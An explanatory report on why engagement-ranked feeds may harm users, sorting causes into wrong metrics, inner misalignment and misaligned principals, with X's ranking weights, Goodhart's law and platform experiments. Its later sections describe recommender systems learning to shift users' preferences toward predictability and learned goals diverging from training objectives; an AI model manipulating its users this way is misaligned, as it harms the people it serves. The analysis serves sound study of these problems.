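# Wrong Metric, Wrong Learned Goal or Wrong Master: Diagnosing the Harms of Engagement-Ranked Feeds

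## How an engagement-ranked feed works and where it can go wrong

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that users see when they open an app such as Facebook, X, YouTube or TikTok. The company orders that list with a recommender system, a program that picks content for each person from a pool too large for anyone to read. Most big feeds are engagement-ranked, which means that a post's place depends mainly on predictions of what the user will do with it. In the industry, engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits.

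Until 2016, Twitter mostly showed people posts and retweets from the accounts they followed, in chronological order, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Facebook already ranked posts in 2010, but it used EdgeRank, a formula engineers had written by hand, which considered how close the user seemed to the poster, the type of item (photos counted for more than text) and its age. Machine learning has since replaced most of these hand-written rules. The order of posts matters because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in theirs.

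Critics blame engagement ranking for the spread of anger and misinformation, for political polarisation and for hours that users later regret. The evidence on some of these harms is mixed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on polarisation. Americans paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised on political issues, while people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who stayed off for two weeks scored higher on a measure of ethnic hostility.

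If a harm is real, it may have one of three causes. The company may have told its system to raise the wrong number, which researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) call outer misalignment. The trained model may have learned some goal other than raising that number, which they call inner misalignment. Or the system may do just what the company wants, at its users' expense, in which case the problem lies with the principal, the person or organisation the system acts for.

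### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

The large platforms' ranking systems are far more alike than different. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published more of its code than its rivals have.

Before anyone opens the app, moderators and automated classifiers remove posts that break the platform's rules, which can still leave billions of items. When a user opens the feed, a fast and fairly crude program cuts this pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. On X, some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble things the user has engaged with. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates for the code X released in 2025, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports roughly 1,500 for the 2023 version. Simple filters then remove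 duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions on each remaining candidate. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, lingering on the post and following its author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The model bases its estimates on the user's past engagement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan reduces the calculation to one question: how did users similar to this one engage with posts similar to this one? The predictions are rough. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with only a little over five in a hundred.

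The system then adds the predictions up, giving each action its own weight:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here S is the post's score, pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them gets a lower score. The highest-scoring posts go to the top. Facebook used the same kind of weighted sum in its 2018 ranking change, and YouTube ranks by a similar measure, the number of minutes it expects the user to watch.

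Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. X published new weights in August 2026. According to The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), an article on a site for content creators, they are 20 for copying a link to the post, 5 each for a reply, a quote and a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The article is a weak source on its own, but Li and Gao report the same weight for replies, and Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian trade-press report that dates the release to 13 August, gives the same 40-to-1 ratio between copying a link and a like.

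Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 2% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 1% and 0.4%. If a like is weighted at 0.5 and a reply at 5, A scores 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015 and B scores 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025, so B ranks first although the user is half as likely to like it. If the company lowers the reply weight to 1, A ranks first, by 0.011 to 0.009. The weight reflects how much the company values a reply, which may be a thank-you or an insult.

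Li and Gao are right to call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights a judgement by the platform. They also point out that adding the weighted predictions, rather than, say, multiplying them, lets any action substitute for any other at a fixed rate. With the August 2026 weights, a ten-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like exactly offsets a one-point decrease in the predicted chance of a reply.

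X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that no one fills the whole screen, and of posts from accounts the user does not follow. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found a default multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow and another of 0.75 for replies, so a reply from such an account keeps about 56% of its original score. After these adjustments, X inserts the advertisements.

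The evidence for this account has limits. The 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited contained thirty ranking weights, all set to zero by default, so outsiders could see which behaviours the system predicted but not which it rewarded. The August 2026 release supplied much of the missing information, though Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Published weights also go out of date. Twitter had already revised its file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* appeared. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it runs the code it publishes.

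### Four quantities and the gaps between them

Purposes can diverge at several points between the person scrolling and the score that orders the posts. It helps to name four quantities.

Users' interest is what they would endorse on reflection, rather than what they click on in the moment. Someone may linger on an angry video, partly enjoy it and wish an hour later that they had gone to bed, but the platform records the time spent watching as a success. Surveys measure users' interest more closely. Stray and colleagues describe platforms that ask users whether a post was worth their time and train models to predict the answer. But surveys reach only a small fraction of users, their wording affects the answers, and people like to give answers that make them look good. Behavioural data, though flawed, is many orders of magnitude more plentiful.

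The firm's aim is what the company wants from the feed. The obvious candidate is long-run profit, though companies also care about reputation and sometimes about civic goals. Ranking posts directly by profit is difficult because the system has to choose among posts for one user at one moment, and nobody has a good way to trace how a single choice affects that user's loyalty or spending a year later. Engagement can be measured within seconds of showing each post. But it is less closely tied to revenue than one might expect. Subscription services depend on renewals, and even on ad-funded services, separate systems with separate objectives often choose the posts and the ads.

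The metric is the quantity that the company trains or tunes its ranking system to raise. On X it is the weighted sum of engagement, and on YouTube it is roughly minutes watched. The neural network inside such a system usually learns only to forecast behaviour accurately. The system favours engagement in the next step, when it sorts posts by those forecasts. Below, "metric" means the quantity that the whole system serves to raise, unless the discussion is about the forecasting model alone.

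The learned goal is what the trained model's behaviour is actually directed towards. Training rewards a model for doing well on past data, and more than one goal can fit that data.

Each diagnosis is a gap between two neighbours in this chain. The firm is a misaligned principal when its aim departs from users' interest and the system otherwise does what the firm wants. This term also covers harm to people who never use the app. For example, a user may enjoy a feed full of election misinformation that harms other voters. Outer misalignment is a gap between the firm's aim and the metric, and inner misalignment is a gap between the metric and the learned goal. A feed can have two of these faults at once, and they can partly cancel, as when a badly chosen metric happens to spare users a harm the firm would have profited from.

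The words "outer" and "inner" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is about machine learning in general. In that paper, the base objective is the quantity that training raises, and the mesa-objective is an objective that the trained model itself uses to choose among its possible outputs. The outer alignment problem is closing the gap between the base objective and "the intended goal of the programmers". The inner alignment problem is closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

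They illustrate the inner problem with a maze. Engineers reward a program for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, so the program could learn either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to the red objects, even though the engineers rewarded the right behavior.

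Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-objective" only when the trained model is itself an optimiser, by which they mean that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Whether a model searches depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its outputs alone.

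A feed's ranking model may not meet the condition, because a network can turn a user's history and a post into fifteen probabilities without searching for anything. The feed as a whole does perform a modest search, since it goes through a thousand or more candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. But engineers specified how that score is calculated, and a mesa-objective is by definition one that training found and programmers did not specify. Inner misalignment in the strict sense could therefore arise in a feed only if the network had learned to run a search of its own.

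The same paper describes a looser notion, the behavioural objective, which is whatever objective a system's behaviour appears to optimise. "Learned goal" is closer to this. The looser notion is easier to apply but also easier to misuse, because with enough ingenuity one can find a behavioural objective for any object. It is useful only when it predicts what the model will do in conditions that differ from training. Researchers also dispute whether the division into outer and inner is sound, but it helps sort out arguments about feeds.

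### Whose goal is the intended one?

Much of the confusion about feeds comes from the phrase "intended goal". Hubinger and colleagues tie it to the programmers. Stray and colleagues say that alignment in recommender systems concerns the intentions of both designers and users. The two definitions agree for a program that someone writes for their own use. They can differ for a feed, because its programmers work for a company that sells its users' attention to advertisers.

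If the intended goal is to serve users' interests, every harm that comes from raising engagement counts as outer misalignment, because the metric has failed to capture what users would endorse. Many of the same harms are not misalignment at all if the intended goal is the firm's, and a feed that makes its users miserable and its owner rich is then well aligned. Two people who accept all the same facts about a feed can disagree about whether it is a textbook alignment failure or works exactly as designed, because they have chosen different goals to measure it against.

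Neither choice is a mistake, but a report has to make one and keep to it. This report uses "outer misalignment" to mean a gap between the metric and what the firm that chose it wanted, and gives the conflict between the firm and its users a separate name. The two need different names because a firm whose metric loses it money has a motive to replace the metric as soon as it sees the figures, whereas a firm that profits from the harm has a motive to leave things alone. The drawback is that "aligned" can sound like praise, which this report does not intend.

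The firm's aim can also be hard to establish. An analyst who infers it from the company's mission statement will find outer misalignment in places where one who infers it from the financial accounts finds none. The engineer who sets the weights, the executive with a quarterly target and the shareholder who plans to hold the stock for twenty years may want different things from the same feed, so the firm may not have a single aim.

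### One harm with three causes

Suppose a company can serve its users a calm feed or an angry one. When asked afterwards, users rate the calm feed 7 out of 10 and the angry feed 4, and these ratings stand in for what is in users' interest. The company wants to earn as much as it can per user over the year, and its metric is how many minutes users spend on the app each day. In every version of this example, the system serves the angry feed, and users would have been happier with the calm one.

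| | Minutes a day: calm feed | Minutes a day: angry feed | Yearly earnings per user: calm feed | Yearly earnings per user: angry feed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | 30 | 40 | $50 | $44 | Outer misalignment |
| Version two | 30 | 40 | $50 | $58 | Misaligned principal |
| Version three | 40 | 30 | $50 | $44 | Inner misalignment |

In version one, the angry feed keeps people on for ten minutes longer but brings in $6 less per user each year. Perhaps advertisers pay less to appear next to arguments, or users burn out and leave within months. The system increased the metric it was given, minutes of use, but that metric was a poor proxy for revenue. With 100 million users, the mistake costs the company $600 million a year, so shareholders and users both have reason to want it fixed. This is outer misalignment whether we take the intended goal to be the company's or the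 users', because increasing minutes serves neither.

Version two changes only the angry feed's earnings, which are now $58, or $8 more than the calm feed's. The system behaves exactly as before and the users are just as unhappy, but by the company's own standard nothing has gone wrong. The angry feed would still win if the engineers ranked by earnings instead of minutes. The label depends on the choice of goal only in this version. Someone who measures against users' interest will call it outer misalignment, while someone who measures against the firm's aim will say that the system is aligned and the firm is the problem.

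In version three the calm feed does better on the metric (40 minutes against 30), in the accounts ($50 against $44) and with users (7 out of 10 against 4). Yet the trained model still puts angry posts at the top. This could happen if angry posts had held people longest in the training data. "Find what keeps this person here" and "find what makes this person angry" would then have matched, like the doors and the colour red, until tastes changed. A better metric would not help, because the calm feed already scores higher on the current one.

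Version three is also the hardest to recognise from outside, because an outdated forecasting model with no goal would overrate angry posts for a while and produce the same figures. Before attributing a learned goal to the model, one would want to see it pick out angry posts with some skill on new topics or among new groups of users, where its training gave it little help, and keep doing so even though those posts bring in fewer minutes.

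## When the metric fails the firm that chose it

A company cannot rank posts by the profit they will bring in years later, so it picks something it can count today, such as clicks or minutes, and hopes that increasing that number will also bring more of what the company wants. In version one of the example above, relying on such a measure cost the company $600 million a year.

The engagement count may well have tracked the company's aim when the company chose it. But the ranking system then searches a huge pool of posts for those that raise the count, and some of them do so without serving the aim. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it.

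### Goodhart's law in numbers

The simplest case has a metric that is right on average. Each post has some true value to the firm, V, and the metric M records that value plus an error, N, so that M = V + N. Suppose that V and N are independent and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. The expected value of a post that scores m is then

E[V | M = m] = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

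The fraction is the share of the metric's variance that comes from value. If value and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a post that scores 4 gets, on average, 2 points from value and 2 from noise. High value or favorable noise can lift a post to the top of a large pool, and the posts at the very top usually have both.

Searching a larger pool widens the gap between the top post's score and its worth. With both variances set to 1, the best-scoring post out of ten scores about 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1. The best-scoring post out of a thousand scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The firm can't see the gap widen because its dashboard shows only the scores.

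Even so, the firm should keep optimising in this case. With a perfect metric it would have found a post worth 3.2, but a post worth 2.3 is still far better than an average one, worth zero. In this mild form of Goodhart's law, optimisation achieves less than the firm hoped. Critics of feeds allege a worse problem, that optimisation makes the product bad.

That can happen only if the error is negatively correlated with the value. When V and N are correlated, the numerator of the fraction becomes var(V) + cov(V, N) and the denominator becomes the variance of M. The fraction turns negative if the errors raise the scores of worthless posts strongly enough. For instance, with var(V) = 1, var(N) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25 and a post that scores 4 has an expected value of −1, so the firm would do better to shuffle the feed.

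Some evidence suggests that real feeds have errors of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Many participants had found that predicted engagement correlated negatively with their companies' own quality scores, and some thought the relationship was stronger for political and health content. A quality score is not the same as value to the firm, but participants generally believed that ranking partly by quality keeps more users in the long run. Most platforms give quality substantial weight, which they would probably not do if engagement captured everything they wanted.

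### Creators learn the metric too

The arithmetic above uses a fixed set of posts. Real posts come from people who want an audience and can see what attracts one. When a creator finds a trick that raises a post's score but not its value, the increase is part of N.

Suppose half of all creators start using lurid thumbnails, which add 2 points to a post's score whatever its quality. The variance of the noise rises from 1 to 2, and the share of the metric's variance that comes from value drops from a half to a third. Then the other half copy them. Every post now has the same 2 extra points, so the ranking is as informative as it was at the start, but every thumbnail is lurid and any creator who gives theirs up falls 2 points behind the rest.

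Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan blames that choice for the clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, that became ubiquitous on the site. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and people finish short videos more often. Narayanan suspects this is why videos under 15 seconds kept dominating after the app lifted its length limit.

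Publishers adapted to Facebook in a more organised way. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. These administrators mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement, as Cunningham and colleagues recount. Facebook later published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. Between 60% and 80% of the posts on the 2021 and 2022 lists failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied.

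Narayanan cites research showing that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Cunningham and colleagues describe an analysis of Facebook and Twitter posts in which users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. This can happen without a ranking algorithm, since people also reshared angry posts on chronological feeds. Ranking by predicted shares adds to the existing reward for such posts, but nobody has cleanly measured how much it adds.

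### A firm that sincerely wants to please

So far we have not specified where the error N comes from. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe one source that would remain even if platforms had no interest in profit. They imagine a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare but which can observe only what users do.

Their comparison is to a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

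In the model, each user has two selves. The reflective self gets value v from each post while it is interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. For each post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The impulsive self reacts faster. Each post appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

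An average session therefore has two parts. In the first, the user reads 1/(1 − q) posts that they want to read and gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user reads another p/(1 − p) posts anyway, losing W on each. Adding these up gives the user's net benefit U and the session length L:

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if U is negative. The figures below use v = 3 and W = 1.

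| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

The platform can see session lengths but not the user's benefit. In both the second and third rows of the table, sessions grow from five posts to nine, so a platform that treats behaviour as a guide to preference will count the two changes as equally successful. Yet one nearly doubled the user's benefit and the other cut it by 40%. If the platform keeps making its feed more moreish, sessions are longest at the exact point where the user gets nothing out of the app. If it goes any further, the user, who until then looked like its best customer, quits "cold turkey".

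More tempting posts may also be better ones, and Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which v rises with p. If v = 3 + 0.8p in the example above, the user does best at p = 0.5, so some extra temptation helps. But session length keeps rising until p is about 0.93, where the benefit is again zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is of roughly equal value. When engagement does mislead, the posts that maximise it must either be more moreish than the posts that would serve users best, or hold people's interest for longer while giving less per post, like a ten-part tutorial where one short video would do.

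This is a clear case of outer misalignment, because the firm's aim is by assumption users' welfare and the metric fails to track it. The model's implications for a firm that wants money are much less clear. A company that earns a fixed amount per post would prefer the fourth row of the table to the first, since 14 posts beat 5, and it loses out only if it goes too far and the user leaves. The model is also purely theoretical. Real platforms record whether people return the next day as well as how long they stay, and nobody has measured p for an actual feed. The model does establish that good intentions are not enough to prevent the problem, which weakens any argument that infers a company's greed from its users' unhappiness alone.

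*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to examine whether users could correct the metric themselves by refusing tempting posts. Posts are either tempting or worthwhile. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a post, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement while learning what type of user it is serving. If tempting posts hold people for 20 minutes and worthwhile ones for 5, a user who wants worthwhile posts must turn down more than three-quarters of the tempting ones before switching to worthwhile ones would increase engagement.

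Refusing costs the user something now and pays off later. When the other users' tastes have set the algorithm against them, refusal is worth it only for users who look far enough ahead:

planning horizon > r(worthwhile) / (r(worthwhile) − r(tempting))

Here r is the reward that the reflective self gets from each kind of post, and the horizon is the number of recommendations the user plans ahead. With rewards of 10 and 8, each refusal gives up 8 to gain 2 on every later recommendation, so the horizon must be longer than five. With rewards of 10 and 9.5, it must be longer than twenty. Users with shorter horizons give in, and the algorithm in effect trains them.

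Shirali then adds a button that lets users signal disinterest for a slight penalty. According to the abstract, such a signal can reduce the required horizon significantly, but in his formula the size of the reduction depends on how tempting the tempting posts are. With rewards of 10 and 8 and a penalty of 0.5 for pressing the button, the horizon shrinks by 55% if tempting posts hold people a third longer than worthwhile ones. It shrinks by 15% if they hold people four times as long, and by only 3% if they hold people ten times as long, which is when users most need the button. The model also makes the generous assumption that users know what each kind of post is worth to them.

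### YouTube gives up on clicks

YouTube's change of metric in 2012 is the best-known case of a platform deciding that it had been optimising the wrong thing. Clicks show that a title and thumbnail worked, but not whether the video delivered what they promised. Creators had learned to put their effort into titles and thumbnails.

YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Narayanan explains that under the new metric, a video that someone opens and abandons after a minute earns one minute, and a video that nobody opens earns none. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's own account that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Retention means people keep choosing to use the service, and companies often measure it by counting daily or monthly active users.

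This case fits every part of the wrong-metric diagnosis. YouTube had an aim, its metric was undermining that aim, and it accepted a visible loss on the old metric to serve the aim better. The change was in the company's interest, so it did not need pressure from a regulator or a moral reason to make it. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from the company's own account, published nine years later, and compares YouTube before and after the change, in a period when much else about it was changing.

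Watch time was a better stand-in than clicks, but still an imperfect one. It is close to the session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which can rise because people are enjoying themselves or because they cannot stop. YouTube also ran into the metric's limits when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than among users who had not received the change. An engineer who judged the change by watch time at three weeks would have cancelled it.

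### Facebook counts interactions

In 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". It measured this aim with a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, so meaning affected the ranking only to the extent that it showed up in those counts.

The company had reason to be wary of such counts. That same year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under Facebook's own scoring system. A 2020 analysis used surveys that asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Among the posts with the greatest reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, "bad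 for the world" answers were more common than average and "good for the world" answers were less common.

These findings, all reported by Cunningham and colleagues, compare posts with one another, not the feed before and after the 2018 change, so they do not show that the change caused the trouble. Some of the trouble is older. According to a BuzzFeed analysis, half of the most-engaged-with Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation.

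Facebook responded to the problem by adding measures of quality to its ranking, including one that compared the traffic a website got from Facebook with the traffic it got elsewhere. In 2021 it went further for political posts and stopped promoting them based on predictions that someone would comment on or share them. It did this even though it had built its ranking around interactions, and comments and shares were two of the main ones.

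Facebook limited that decision to political posts. Narayanan, writing two years later, still describes the company as optimising for a weighted average that includes comments and reshares. If Facebook thought that comments and shares were a bad guide everywhere, it had a reason to drop them everywhere, but it kept them for other posts. Perhaps they are a better guide to what people want from friends and hobby groups than to what they want from politics. Or perhaps, since politics is only part of the feed, dropping them everywhere would have reduced activity too much. Platforms also care about quality for reasons other than retention, such as pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press, so the 2021 change does not prove that the old weights had been hurting the business.

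### Short tests and long aims

Ranking weights are only one place where a proxy metric can go wrong. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something. The company sets top-line goals such as revenue or daily users. Teams have goals that run for six to twelve months. Individual changes have to pass an experiment that typically lasts one or two weeks. The ranking formula, at the lowest level, uses predicted clicks and comments. A feed can drift away from the company's aim because the experiments reward the wrong changes, even if every weight looked sensible when an engineer chose it.

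*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the report, large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Participants agreed unanimously that companies care most about long-term business results but cannot run ordinary experiments long enough to see them. Companies therefore extrapolate from short-term results.

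Facebook's experiment with notifications shows how this can mislead a company about its own interests. A data science team sent some users only the few notifications they were most likely to find relevant. Usage fell, and after a test of ordinary length the team would have gone back to sending more. Instead, it kept the experiment running for a year. According to the team's account, quoted in the personal blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), usage gradually rose until these users were using Facebook more than those who received the usual number of notifications. The team's explanation is that people who were interrupted less began opening the app of their own accord.

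In this case, doing better on the company's short-run metric meant lower user satisfaction and lower long-run usage, as in version one of the example. The account comes from the company and gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Instagram, which Meta also owns, has since reported results consistent with this. Meta (2022) replaced a model that sent the notifications people were most likely to click with one that sent those most likely to change what people did. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a further cut in volume and a higher click-through rate. The higher rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because dropping notifications that people ignore raises it even if nobody's behaviour changes.

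Facebook ran a similar test on the feed itself, removing some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. The measures that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ads farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Microsoft found a similar pattern when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which looks like engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

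The people who run the experiments do not think that short-run engagement regularly misleads the firms that rely on it. Most of the participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered reversals like these rare, and they agreed that published work probably exaggerates how common they are, because a reversal makes a better story. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

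That is good evidence against a general failure, but it is weaker evidence against a failure in feeds than the headline figure suggests. A comparison at two months can miss a slower reversal. The reversal in the notifications experiment took up to a year, and the one in Facebook's quality test appeared at some unreported point between one month and two years. Participants said reversals are more common with aggressive monetisation in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to content relevance and quality, and quality is what critics of engagement ranking complain about.

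Engagement ranking as a whole serves the companies that use it. When Facebook and Instagram put some users on a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that similar losses on other platforms have lasted for months or years. The wrong-metric diagnosis is therefore much more convincing for particular ingredients, such as clickbait or excess notifications, than for engagement ranking in general.

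### Is "functional misalignment" a faulty metric?

Much writing about social media blames nearly everything on the wrong metric. For example, *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) argues that engagement metrics cover too short a period and leave out too many people, including users' future selves and people who never use the platform. It also argues that a system will learn outrage if outrage raises attention, but offers no evidence that this has happened. The two flaws in the metric can affect the company differently. Too short a horizon may eventually cost it money, while ignoring bystanders may do them great harm at no cost to the company.

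Lerman (2026) makes the fullest recent case in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. She defines functional misalignment as a mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals that their predictions are meant to serve. Quick emotional reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgements, so the algorithm favours them. What it shows people then affects their behaviour, which becomes its next training data, and across millions of users this loop produces polarisation and distress. She stresses that the misalignment is "functional, not intended", and that more data or better predictions would not fix it.

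The first step of this argument describes a real way a metric can fail, and it agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues. Her best example is the MusicLab experiment, which involved no advertising. People rated songs by unknown artists, which the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, different songs won in otherwise identical groups, and quality was a poor predictor of success. Behaviour can therefore be a bad proxy for value even when nobody profits from the difference.

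But the paper does not show that platforms chose a metric that fails the platforms themselves. Lerman measures the mismatch against what people want, need or value, not against what the firm wanted. The predictions may be "intended to serve" human goals, but she does not say by whom. Her framework would describe a company that profits from outrage in the same way as one that loses money on it.

Her conclusion then turns from the metric to the "structural incentives" that, in her view, make misalignment the easiest course for any platform that competes for attention. She calls on policymakers to redesign them. But if competition rewards the present metric, then the metric serves the company, and the fault lies in the conflict between the company and its users, which is the misaligned-principal diagnosis. The wrong-metric diagnosis could also hold if platforms were losing long-term users by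 chasing short-term attention, but she would need evidence of such losses, and the paper is conceptual and reports no new data. It also cites a large field experiment in which alternative rankings modestly reduced polarisation without substantial losses of engagement. If platforms can change the feed and lose so little engagement, their incentive to leave it alone is weaker than her conclusion implies.

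### A firm that knows and carries on

One objection to this account is that a company may choose a bad metric by mistake, but if it keeps using the metric after its own staff have shown it the effects, it has made a choice. Continuing to blame a faulty proxy then makes excuses for the company.

The objection is right in some cases. If a company knows that its metric harms users, has a workable replacement and keeps the metric because it earns more, then the metric matches the company's aim. A feed that began as an honest mistake can therefore become a conflict of interest without any change to its code, if the people in charge come to understand the mistake and keep the metric because they like its results.

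However, a company can know that a metric is flawed without knowing what to replace it with. Platforms would like to find the ranking weights that maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to estimate them. Doing so by experiment would take many large, long trials, and in ordinary usage data the effect of the feed is hard to separate from differences between users. Surveys could supply some of the missing information, though they have their own faults. A company may therefore keep a metric it distrusts because it has no better one.

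What the staff found also matters. A finding that clickbait drives users away within two years is evidence of outer misalignment, as this report uses the term, because it shows that the metric is damaging the business. A finding that popular posts are often bad for the world is not such evidence, since the company may never have meant its metric to prevent harm to society.

By that standard, YouTube had a metric problem in 2012 and fixed it. Facebook's notifications experiment revealed one too, but only after a year. Facebook's feed after 2018 is harder to classify. The internal analyses of 2019 and 2020 were mostly about quality and harm to the world, and the 2021 decision to stop rewarding predicted comments and shares applied only to politics. The quality test suggests that some of the low-quality material was bad for Facebook too, which supports the wrong-metric diagnosis for clickbait.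 There is no comparable evidence that Facebook lost anything by promoting angry but genuine comment threads. If it lost nothing, the objection holds, and the metric was working as the company wanted.

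## When the ranking model learns to change its users

The metrics discussed so far failed because they measured users' tastes badly or because creators learned to game them. In both cases, the tastes themselves did not change. But a feed also affects the people who read it, and some people are easier to engage than others. A ranking system could therefore raise its metric either by finding better posts for its users or by making its users easier to engage.

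The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this possibility famous in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping AI under control. He argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks changes people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable, as well as showing them what they like to click on. In his account, people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

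An example with invented numbers shows why predictable users might produce more clicks. Suppose a moderate clicks on 8% of political posts from either side, while a partisan clicks on 15% from one side and 1% from the other. In an evenly mixed feed, both click on 8%. But if the ranking model can predict which side the partisan favors, it can show only that side's posts and get 15 clicks per hundred. The moderate clicks on 8 per hundred whatever the mix, so turning a moderate into a partisan nearly doubles the clicks.

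Russell makes three claims: that feeds change what people want, that the metric rewards those changes, and that training selected the ranking model because of them. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. Newspapers and friends also change what people want, though no metric rewards them for it, and a metric may reward a strategy that no model learns. Evidence that people's opinions change after they use a feed supports only the first claim, though critics often present it as evidence about the algorithm.

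### Incentives that training can hide

Experiments on the claim about training begin with Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm's own output causes in the data it later receives. The change can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions prevents crashes. But Krueger and colleagues regard it as a form of cheating when the designers wanted better predictions and the system instead made users easier to predict.

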